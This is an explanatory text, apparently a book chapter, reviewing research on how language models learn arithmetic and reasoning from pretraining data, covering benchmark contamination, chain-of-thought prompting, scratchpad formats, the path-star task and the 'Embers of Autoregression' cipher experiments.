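If models learn procedures from text, researchers can also ask when they learn each one. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test based on the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that 41 American states use. The researchers wrote formal rules for 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade, generated problems from the rules and calculated the answers with a program. GPT-4 then turned the problems into words. To catch mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4 translate each word problem back into symbols and discarded it if the answer had changed. Since the problems were new, a model could not have memorised them from an existing test.

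They ran the test on saved versions of Pythia-12B from different points in its pretraining. After 28,000 steps, about a fifth of the way through, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. After 57,000 steps, it scored 37 percent on that skill and did about as well on first-grade word problems with numbers up to 20. About halfway through, it began to evaluate expressions with exponents, a sixth-grade skill. At the end of pretraining, it scored at least 30 percent on only seven of the 44 skills.

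In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, the group repeated the analysis with Olmo, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions. According to Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), the skills tended to appear in roughly the order schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, although the model received most of its training data in a jumbled order.

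One explanation for the school order is that later skills build on earlier ones, as they do for children. Another is that first-grade problems are easier and more common in text, so a model would learn them sooner even if no other skill depended on them. Exponents appeared early, which suggests that models don't always follow the school order, perhaps because squares and cubes of small numbers are few enough to memorise. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by removing simple sums from the training text and checking whether the model still learned algebra. Part of the early improvement had little to do with mathematics, since Pythia often repeated the question at first and only later began to produce responses.

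The same test exposed a weakness in much stronger, post-trained models. GPT-4o got 90 percent of additions and subtractions of fractions right. The researchers then asked two follow-up questions that changed one of the fractions or added another, and GPT-4o got all three answers right only 61 percent of the time. If each answer independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, all three would be right 73 percent of the time, so ordinary errors explain 17 points of the 29-point fall. Mishra and colleagues suspect that problems with follow-up questions are much rarer in pretraining text than single problems.

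### What "internet text" includes now

Developers now choose and arrange much of the text used in pretraining, so "internet text" here does not mean a random sample of web pages. Cohere's training text had separate sources for code, scientific papers, mathematics and trivia, and Wikipedia. It also contained documents that look as if a chatbot wrote them. The most influential document for the question about the tallest mountain opens with an instruction to write trivia questions and answers, then supplies them. Pretraining on such documents already gives a base model some training in following instructions.

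Developers can change how much arithmetic affects the average loss by choosing the training text. If they add enough worked problems that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, instead of one in 100,000 as in the earlier example, learning to add lowers the average loss a hundred times as much. The objective is still to predict the next token, but training now pushes the model much harder toward learning addition. When a recent base model does well at mathematics, the choice of text may therefore be as responsible as prediction itself.

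*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, shows how deliberate these choices can be. In a first phase of 0.99 trillion tokens, the model's developers ordered general documents from simple to complex vocabulary but fed in code and mathematics separately. They found that a document's vocabulary is a poor guide to how difficult its reasoning is. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, this schedule lowered the loss on mathematics from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte and raised the loss on general benchmarks by 0.03 to 0.09. The loss on code fell from 1.99 to 0.81, but the compared samples didn't match, so the developers trust only the direction of that change.

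Experiments that control the training data are better evidence about cause than rankings of influence. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on sequences without ordinary meaning, generated by simple algorithms, and then on normal text, code or mathematics. Starting this way improved the later training in several domains, and the artificial data could also replace some of the normal data. The result fits Karpathy's suggestion that a model's general circuits are separable from its knowledge of facts, since the sequences contain no facts about the world.

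However, the benefits depend on what the algorithms do. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in small transformers, particular types of procedural data improved particular skills. Likewise, the Cohere study found that a document's influence stayed within one kind of problem. Some type of text may still improve all kinds of reasoning, but so far there is stronger evidence that specific procedures improve specific skills.

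### Test problems in the training text

Text rich in mathematics is also likely to include the problems researchers use as tests. The two most common tests are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, whose problems come from past competitions and have long been public. Outsiders can rarely search the training text as OpenAI did for GPT-3, so they look for signs of memorisation in a model's output.

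One way to test whether a model has seen a problem before is to cut the problem off partway and let the model continue. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialised in mathematics, was given the first 60 percent of each problem and reproduced the rest for more than half of them. A model that hadn't encountered the problems could hardly guess that many endings, although a few, such as "What is the value of x?", are easy to guess. Qwen3 models gave similar results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also solved 63.8 percent of the problems when given only the first 80 percent of their text. That is weaker evidence, because a capable solver can sometimes infer what the missing part asks.

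Other open models show signs of the same problem. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives contamination scores on MATH of 45.9 percent for Qwen3-4B, 26.3 for Gemma-2-2B, 51.2 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8 for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8 for Pythia-1.4B. The Llama and Falcon models were instruction-tuned, so their scores may partly reflect text from that stage. Every model had a contamination score of zero on a version of GSM8K with the same wording but redefined arithmetic operators, which suggests that the method responds to memorised text and not just to the style of the problems.

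The effect of contamination on a model's score is harder to estimate. *DCR* (2025) lowers the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 59.5 to 38.0 percent to adjust for it. The adjustment multiplies the raw accuracy by one minus an estimated contamination rate of 36.1 percent, which in effect assumes that the model would have failed that share of the problems it got right if they had been new. The model could surely have solved some of those problems anyway.

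An adjustment for contamination can also be too small. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems. It applies that percentage to the 393 problems its own base model solved, and estimates that contamination could account for at most 214 of them. The true number could be higher if a model is more likely to solve problems it has memorised than other problems.

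Across the models tested, accuracy on the new problems in *MathCAMPS* had a correlation of 0.865 with accuracy on GSM8K, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that contamination does not play a major role in the progress of recent models. The correlation makes it unlikely that a few models rank high mainly because they memorised answers, but it would be just as high if contamination had raised every model's GSM8K score by ten points.

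## Writing out intermediate steps

Models that do well on GSM8K or MATH usually write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can raise accuracy a great deal, because a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token.

GPT-J passes every token through each of its 28 layers once, however hard the next token is to predict. The model can do many things in parallel within those layers, such as estimating a sum while working out its last digit, but it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can fit, the model has to give an answer before finishing the calculation.

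Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. Inside the network, attention carries information only upwards, from one layer at earlier tokens to the next layer at later tokens, so the lower layers can't use a result computed in the top layer. Once the model writes that result as a token, it becomes part of the input and every layer can process it, so the text acts as working memory.

### One multiplication, done both ways

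To answer "23 × 14 =" immediately, a model has to begin the answer, 322, with the next token. Even the first digit depends on the whole calculation, because 23 × 10 is only 230, and adding 23 × 4 = 92 takes the total past 300. The model therefore has to find both products and add them in a single pass.

To work out 23 × 14 in steps, the model writes "23 × 10 = 230. 23 × 4 = 92. 230 + 92 = 322." Each result takes one short calculation on numbers already in the text. GPT-3 could usually do additions like the last one without writing out steps, even though it got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

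But every written step can also go wrong, and the chances of getting each step right multiply, as they did for the digits of a sum. If a model gets each of four steps right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it solves a fraction p⁴ of the problems, which is 13 percent if p is 0.6 and 66 percent if p is 0.9. A moderate improvement in each step can therefore greatly raise the final score, but a model with unreliable steps may do no better than if it guessed the answer directly.

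### The experiments of 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of a prompt containing eight solved word problems. The standard version gave only the answer to each problem, and the other also gave a short worked solution. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

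Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put no examples in the prompt in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Training | Prompt | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | pretraining only | eight examples | 17.9 | 56.9 |
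| code-davinci-002 | pretraining only, with much code | eight examples | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | post-trained | eight examples | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | pretraining only | no examples | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | post-trained | no examples | 10.4 | 40.7 |

PaLM is a Google model, and the other two are OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. Current models score far higher, but these results are still useful because few recent experiments compare the same base model with and without intermediate steps. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain text-davinci-002's gain, because Kojima and colleagues report that its training data ended in June 2021, and GSM8K was released that October.

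The clearest evidence about pretraining comes from the original GPT-3, which had no training beyond next-token prediction. Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems that take several steps. With no examples in the prompt, it got 3.3 percent right when it answered at once and 19.0 percent when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". With eight examples, it got 8.1 percent right when the examples left out the steps and 44.3 percent when they included them.

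An early post-trained version, text-davinci-001, scored 47.8 percent when prompted with "Let's think step by step", far above the base model's 19.0. With eight worked examples, it scored 36.8 percent, somewhat below the base model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller difference may not mean much. Still, post-training seems to have mostly taught this model to respond to the phrase, and the base model could do about as well once the prompt showed it what kind of text to write. The later text-davinci-002 reached 93.0 percent with examples, so something in its training had improved the steps themselves. That improvement could have come from post-training, different pretraining text, or both.

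Worked examples did not help small models. On GSM8K, the examples lowered the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model from 4.0 to 2.4 percent and that of the smallest PaLM from 4.9 to 4.1 percent. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, as one would expect if p in the earlier formula were low.

### What the steps contribute

The steps might help for reasons other than working memory, such as giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, or helping it retrieve relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion weights, which got 6.5 percent of GSM8K right without steps and 14.3 percent with them. Accuracy was 6.4 percent when the examples replaced the steps with one dot for each character in the equation, and 6.1 percent when the steps came after the answer.

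The first result fits the account of attention above. Dots give the network more vectors to compute in parallel, but a dot can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. This result doesn't prove that extra computation alone is useless, since LaMDA had presumably never learned to calculate while writing dots. The second result shows that the model uses the steps to reach its answer.

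Wei and colleagues checked the steps LaMDA wrote for 50 GSM8K problems it answered correctly and found faulty reasoning in only one or two. Among 50 wrong answers, 46 percent had nearly correct steps with a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Arithmetic was a minor obstacle for the strongest models. PaLM's score rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent when a calculator program recomputed the equations it wrote.

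Writing out steps also helped with problems longer than the examples in the prompt. In one task, PaLM had to join the last letters of several words, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". The examples all had two words. With steps, PaLM got 94.8 percent right on three words and 63.0 percent on four. Without steps, it got only 7.6 percent right on two words.

The wording of the prompt matters mainly because it affects what kind of text is likely to follow. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7 percent with no added phrase, 78.7 after "Let's think step by step" and 77.3 after the single word "First,". It scored 18.8 after "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5 after "Abrakadabra!". Worked solutions often begin with "First,", so a model that has learned to continue documents will tend to write one after it, even though the word contains no advice on how to solve the problem. A plain question makes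 an immediate answer likely, because many documents print only the question and its answer, leaving out the working the writer did in their head or on paper.

### A scratchpad that did not help with addition

In June 2022, Akyürek and Akyürek (MIT) tested the method on addition in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, mostly with code-davinci-002. The prompts contained three solved additions, either with the answer alone or with a scratchpad, a fixed layout that works through the columns from right to left and records each digit and carry. The scratchpad did not improve accuracy on ordinary sums. Two prompts similar to "think step by step", without examples, did not work either.

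One reason is that the model could already add short numbers in a single pass, so it needed working memory less. The tokeniser also matters because it does not split numbers into single digits. Akyürek and Akyürek suggest that the model had probably not learned to add digit by digit, whereas the scratchpad forced it to.

They then put commas between the digits of the same sums. The model now failed with ordinary examples, and the scratchpad helped a great deal. It helped most when it stated every intermediate value and labelled the carry, so that the model did not have to infer which number in "1+8+9" was the carried one. Even then, the model was less accurate than it was on sums in the usual format without a scratchpad. A base model thus had a good method for sums written in one familiar way and could not apply it to another format, but it could follow a procedure spelled out in the prompt.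 The tests used 100 sums for each number length, so small differences between the prompts mean little.

### Why text can teach step-by-step reasoning

Writing out steps adds no information that the question and the model's weights don't already contain, so it isn't obvious why it should help. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski et al., 2023) attributes the benefit to how text is organised. Text tends to mention closely related things together. For example, many documents connect France with Paris, and many connect Paris with its oceanic climate, but few may connect "the capital of France" directly with "oceanic". A model therefore estimates the first two connections well and the third badly. When asked about the climate of the capital of France, it can first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then answer using only the connections it estimates well.

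In symbols, for a starting fact A, an intermediate fact B and an answer C:

p(C | A) = Σ_B p(C | B) · p(B | A)

Training gives good estimates of both factors on the right, even though A and C rarely occur together. A model that writes B before C in effect samples B given A, then C given B. The equation holds exactly only if A gives no further information about C once B is in the text.

The argument rests on the assumption that training text consists of overlapping local clusters. If A and C often appeared together, the model could learn their connection directly and would gain little from intermediate steps. If Paris did not appear both in documents about France and in documents about climates, the model could not use it to connect the two. Arithmetic seems to fit the assumption well, because text seldom includes the product of two random two-digit numbers but very often includes the small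 products and sums needed to calculate it.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves more generally that even simple next-token predictors can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training data include the intermediate steps. Every program consists of many small operations. If the text shows the result after each one, the predictor only has to learn how to get from one line to the next, which is easy, and it can then carry out the whole program by writing line after line.

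The theorem depends on the intermediate steps being in the training data. A post on a mathematics forum may go from a quadratic equation to "so x = 4" in one line, and an invoice shows a total with no working. The theorem doesn't show that a model can learn to make such leaps, or to factor large numbers. But it suggests why textbooks and worked solutions might contribute more to a model's reasoning than their share of the text would imply.

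Neither result requires the steps in real text to be correct. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that if the early steps in the training text carry information about the answers that follow, a model that matches this text closely enough will have the same property. But these are the writers' answers, which may be wrong, so a model could learn from muddled forum posts to reason confidently to a wrong answer.

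To check how often this happens, the researchers stopped models at several points in a chain of thought and sampled many continuations. They then measured the correlation between how certain the model was about its final answer and how much probability it gave to the right one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together. On GSM8K, the average correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B and 0.76 for its instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were −0.30 and 0.64. However, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B already reached 0.78.

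So pretraining alone can produce the alignment, at least with the text that Alibaba used for Qwen, but it often doesn't. Part of the difference may reflect accuracy. A model that settles on a wrong answer gets a negative value, so models that solve fewer problems tend to have lower averages.

### Changing the format of the sums

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights from scratch, using ordinary next-token prediction, on additions of numbers with up to three digits. They controlled all of the training text and varied only how the sums were written.

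In the plain format, the answer starts with its leading digit, as people write it, but a carry from the units can change that digit. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that a procedure writing the leading digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start.

In the reversed format, the answer starts with the units digit. Each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column before. The text doesn't record the carry, but the model can work it out from the digits already written. If a column with 8 and 7 produced a 5, it must have carried a 1.

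Two other formats include the intermediate steps. A simplified scratchpad gives the digit and carry for each column, and a detailed one shows every operation. The table shows how many training examples the small transformer needed to reach 100 percent accuracy, and how accurately two versions of GPT-3 did addition after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples in each format.

| Format | Examples needed by the small model | Largest GPT-3 (percent) | Smallest GPT-3 (percent) |
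|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | never reached 100 percent | 34 | 0.3 |
| Reversed | over 4,000 | 80.9 | 6.3 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 88.7 | 0.6 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

With the detailed scratchpad, the smallest GPT-3 did as well as the largest, which is close to what one would expect from Malach's theorem. But a detailed scratchpad makes each example much longer, and the small model needed fewer training tokens with the reversed format than with any other. Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar format can also interfere with what a pretrained model has already learned.

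The small model did more than memorise sums. When the researchers removed 500 numbers from the training data, half of all those with up to three digits, it still correctly answered 94 percent of sums containing them in the plain format and 100 percent in the reversed one. Razeghi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that GPT-J did worse with rare numbers. One difference is that Lee's model handled numbers one character at a time, so a new number still consisted of familiar digits.

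The model could not handle numbers longer than those it had trained on, though. It even struggled with a length that the researchers had left out of training while including both shorter and longer ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned a mapping for the lengths in its training data rather than a flexible algorithm. Written steps made that mapping easier to learn but did not extend it to other lengths.

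Nearly all sums on the internet are in the plain format, which was the hardest to learn from. This may help explain why base models needed so much text and so many weights before they could add.

### Learning from every token

Next-token prediction also trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. In "48 + 76 = 124", nothing before the 76 indicates that 76 comes next, so training the model to predict it seems like a wasteful way to teach reasoning. One might expect better results from a loss that covers only the answer.

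Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, compared computing the loss on all tokens with computing it on the answer alone. They trained a GPT-2 network with 125 million weights from scratch on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the network has to decide whether a statement is true, given facts and rules about invented characters. With the loss on the answer alone, the network learned faster at first but stopped at about 80 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. With the loss on all tokens, it learned more slowly but reached 100 percent.

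The researchers designed another version of the test to catch memorised answers. The question "Lily is shy" might be true given the facts in one puzzle and false given those in another. For each such question, they put a puzzle with one answer in the training set and kept a puzzle with the opposite answer for testing. The network that learned only from answers did well at first, then began to memorise the answer to each question and got worse on the test puzzles. The network that learned from all tokens stayed close to 100 percent for much longer. Both networks had trouble with two-step puzzles whose questions used words absent from the training questions.

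Lin and colleagues think the unpredictable tokens act as noise that keeps the network from fitting the training answers too closely. Another possibility is that predicting the facts teaches the network something useful about how they fit together. A second experiment favours the noise explanation. The network had to apply pairs of simple operations, such as "add 5, then add 1", to a number surrounded by random padding. The training data gave a deliberately false result for one pair, and the test was whether the network would still get the same two operations right in the opposite order. Training on all tokens made a correct answer more likely, although the padding contained nothing to learn.

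The advantage was small or absent for classifying texts by topic, and it almost vanished when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model. The evidence therefore concerns small networks and artificial puzzles, but it counts against the idea that irrelevant tokens in a training text must get in the way of learning to reason.

### A simple graph that defeats next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, found a task where the training objective itself seems to cause models to fail. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a central start node. It also receives the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them.

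Suppose there are three arms, S–A–B–C, S–D–E–F and S–G–H–K, and the goal is F. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the answer is S, D, E, F. A person would trace the connections back from F to E to D to find which arm to take.

Training goes wrong as follows.

1. During training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in front of it, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it has to predict E, the text already contains D.
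2. To predict E, it therefore only needs to look up what comes after D in the list. The same trick gives F from E. The researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.
3. Only the choice of D requires a search through the graph. Without the cheat, the model would have had to learn parts of that search to predict E and F as well. Now those tokens are easy and teach it nothing about searching.
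4. What remains is a single token that depends on several lookups in a row, with no intermediate result to learn from. The model fails to learn it and picks an arm at random.

The model's average loss can still be low. Guessing among three arms adds a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, on one token, and the other tokens add almost none. If each arm is ten nodes long, the average loss is about 0.11 nats per token, even though the model takes the wrong path two times in three.

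To check this account, Bachmann and Nagarajan started the model on the first node of a wrong arm. It followed that arm to the end, even though the goal wasn't there. They also trained models without showing them the correct earlier nodes, so they had to produce the whole path without the cheat. In some cases these models learned the task, which supports the account. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that this remedy did not work consistently, and that models can learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing when the training examples are arranged differently. The failure therefore depends partly on how the problem is presented, not only on the training objective.

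Another reply follows from the experiments on addition. If the model writes the path backwards, from F to E to D to S, it can find each token with a simple lookup, just as each digit of a sum is easy to compute when the model starts with the units. It could also write the backward search as a chain of thought and then give the path in the usual order. The two results are compatible because the original task leaves out the steps that Malach's theorem requires.

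How much this failure matters for real language models depends on how often human text hides the planning behind it in the same way, as published proofs often do. A proof may open with "consider the function g(x) = x² − 3x", which the author found after an afternoon of failed attempts, and each later line follows easily from the one before. A model can learn to predict the later lines very well while learning little about how to find the first. The failed attempts would be useful training text, but authors seldom publish them. This is one reason developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, which can lead models to write much longer reasoning, including false starts, before answering.

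## Tasks that are rare in internet text

Following the rule of a simple cipher gives the right answer whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or nonsense. A model trained to predict text might find the ordinary sentence easier to decode, because its training rewarded it for expecting ordinary sentences. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The title refers to the traces that autoregression, or next-token prediction, leaves on tasks that seem unrelated to it.

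They compare these traces to human back pain. Walking on two legs strains the spine, which is hard to understand without knowing that the mammalian body evolved for walking on four. They argue that someone who wants to know where a language model will fail should similarly ask what it was trained to do. Both models also had post-training, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because pretraining makes up much more of their training.

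### Why probability could matter when only one answer is right

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions:

- Models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even if the rare task is no more complex.
- Models do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.
- Models do worse when the input is unlikely, but this effect is smaller.

The prediction about tasks is simple, since a model has had more practice at whatever its training text shows more often. The one about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

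P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. On the right, P(input | output) measures how well the answer fits the question, and P(output) is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. In a cipher, only one message fits the code, so P(input | output) is zero for every other message and P(output) can't change the result. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will also give other messages a little probability, so P(output) can affect its answer.

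One of the test sentences shows how strong the pull toward likely words can be. GPT-4 had to decode "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" from rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and that people use online to hide spoilers. It decoded the last word, "bjy", as "own", although "own" would be "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "owl" producing "bjy" and, wrongly, 0.01 to "own" producing it. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence, "own" gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and "owl" gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the model chooses "own" with a probability of about 92 percent. If the wrong value were 0.00001, the model would choose "owl" about 99 times in 100.

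The equation describes the problem a model is trained to solve. McCoy and colleagues expect the model's behaviour to reflect that problem however the network works inside, and they don't claim that it computes these two factors separately.

Input probability should matter less, because it affects accuracy only when a model needs to have seen that particular input. Birthdays are the extreme case, since a birthday can't be worked out from a name. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 percent of the public figures who appear most often in web text and for 23 percent of those who appear least often.

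### Common and rare versions of the same task

The researchers tested the first prediction by pairing common tasks with rare ones that take about the same amount of work. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when the prompt simply asked for the answer.

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51 | Decode a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
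| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
| Translate into Pig Latin, adding "-ay" | 39 | Use an invented version, adding "-uv" | 13 |

Shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are the most convincing case because "Embers of Autoregression" tested all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages correctly with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2, and less than 3 percent with every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. Differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern, but it fits how often each shift appears online. Textbook explanations tend to use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13, which is over 100 times more common in web text than 12. When a message with a shift of 12 read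 "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same message perfectly with a shift of 13. The fit isn't exact, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift in the web text searched for the paper. GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix.

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 correctly converted 328 to 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2. Its answer is close to 459.2, the product before adding 31, so it may have skipped the addition. In another version of the test, the two formulas had the same answers instead of the same inputs, and GPT-4 still got 44 percent right on the common formula and none on the rare one.

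The rare tasks might be harder in themselves. People find it difficult to recite the alphabet backwards, so sorting words in reverse might also take more work. Sorting numbers provides a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways, with 82 and 80 percent right, so it had no general trouble with reversing an order.

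### Likely and unlikely answers

To test the second prediction, the researchers kept the task the same and varied how probable the answer was. They took 100 sentences from a news site, had another language model swap some words for improbable ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three versions and asked the models to decode them.

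GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 fell from 51 percent on ordinary sentences to 13 percent on shuffled ones. Its accuracy at putting a reversed list of words back in order fell from 97 to 53 percent. The largest drop, from 83 to 2 percent, came when it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. GPT-4 tended to rearrange the words into a sensible sentence instead of making the swaps.

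The same bias appears in counting. When shown 29 copies of a letter, GPT-4 answered 30, a much more common number in text. Its accuracy at counting words was more closely related to how often the correct number appears in text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than to how large the number is (0.70).

Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21 percent. The correct output is English when decoding and gibberish when encoding, so this gap supports the prediction that the answer's probability matters more than the input's. The input's probability had a small effect on encoding and no detectable effect in several other tasks.

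The two main effects have different sources. Poor results on rare tasks come from the training text, since almost any learning system improves with practice. A model trained on the same text with another objective would probably do poorly on them too. The tendency to give likely answers is closer to what the objective rewards. It is often useful, since a user who types "their owl" usually means "their own". McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also make this particular mistake, though they didn't test any. They think people would be better at ignoring probability on the other tasks, where the rule is clear.

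### Shallow imitation or a procedure with a bias

These results could mean that GPT-4 only imitates decoding by producing text that looks like a decoded message, or that it follows a real procedure but makes errors because it favors likely text. Its errors help distinguish between these explanations, and they differ between common and rare shifts.

With a shift of 13, GPT-4's wrong answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the right ones. In many of them, most words were correct and GPT-4 had replaced one or two with similar, more plausible words, such as "changed" for "chanted". Getting that close requires decoding most of the letters. GPT-4 also got 13 percent of the shuffled sentences exactly right, and a system that only wrote fluent English would never produce those sentences.

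Counting a sentence as correct only if every letter is right also makes the fall from 51 to 13 percent look larger than it is, as can happen when a sum is marked wrong for a single digit. If a sentence has 50 letters and errors are independent, those scores correspond to 98.7 and 96.0 percent of letters correct.

With a shift of 10, the answers were on average 68.4 edits away from the message, and some were unrelated to it. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The equation predicts such answers from a model that can barely decode the cipher. The input has almost no effect on the answer, so the model outputs whatever text is most likely, which can fairly be called "shallow imitation".

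So GPT-4 had a procedure for rot-13 that worked on new messages, but when it answered directly, it had no general procedure for shifting letters by a given number. It may have learned a separate table of letters for each of the three common shifts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may instead have memorised the rot-13 spellings of particular words. Either explanation would fit Ruis and colleagues' finding that a document's influence was limited to one kind of problem.

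The researchers argue that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. For most tests they used a plain prompt that they knew wasn't the best one. On shift ciphers they also tried prompts that asked for written steps. Decoding accuracy rose a good deal, but GPT-4 still did best with common shifts and likely sentences. Telling GPT-4 that the 9/5 formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit made it more accurate, as one would expect. Adding an uninformative sentence saying that it had to return an answer based on an input also improved accuracy, which is hard to explain on either reading.

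"Embers of Autoregression" also points out that this perspective makes the models' successes more impressive, because it is remarkable that statistical systems for predicting the next word can do rot-13 at all. Nobody designed the training to teach ciphers, yet it produced the 51 percent accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence as well as the 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

### Reasoning models

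In an early test of whether further training removes these effects, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 a selection of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. OpenAI had released o1 in preview in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering.

The effect of task frequency shrank the most. On the original test sets, o1 did about as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones, such as decoding messages with a shift of 12 rather than 13, or forming acronyms from second rather than first letters. This could partly be because both versions were easy enough for o1 to score highly. The difference reappeared in harder versions of two tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse.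 When the hidden messages were less likely sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with 12.

On shift ciphers, o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more likely message, with accuracy ranging from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely.

Some of the difficulty now appeared as longer reasoning instead of errors. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent using the words' first letters and 99.9 percent using their second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second version. In all four tasks that varied how likely the answer was, it also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. In three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, however, it used about the same number of tokens for both. Two tasks with similar accuracy scores can therefore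 require very different amounts of reasoning.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could survive. The model still writes each token of its reasoning by prediction, so likely text has an advantage at every step. And if o1 in effect weighs several lines of reasoning against each other, it may favour one that leads to a plausible sentence. GPT-4o, a model without o1's training, shows how a bias can affect the answer even when the reasoning is correct. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. Moving each letter back three places gives "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o wrote a correct chain of reasoning but answered "ranker zlmqwe", decoding the gibberish second word correctly but replacing the first with an English word.

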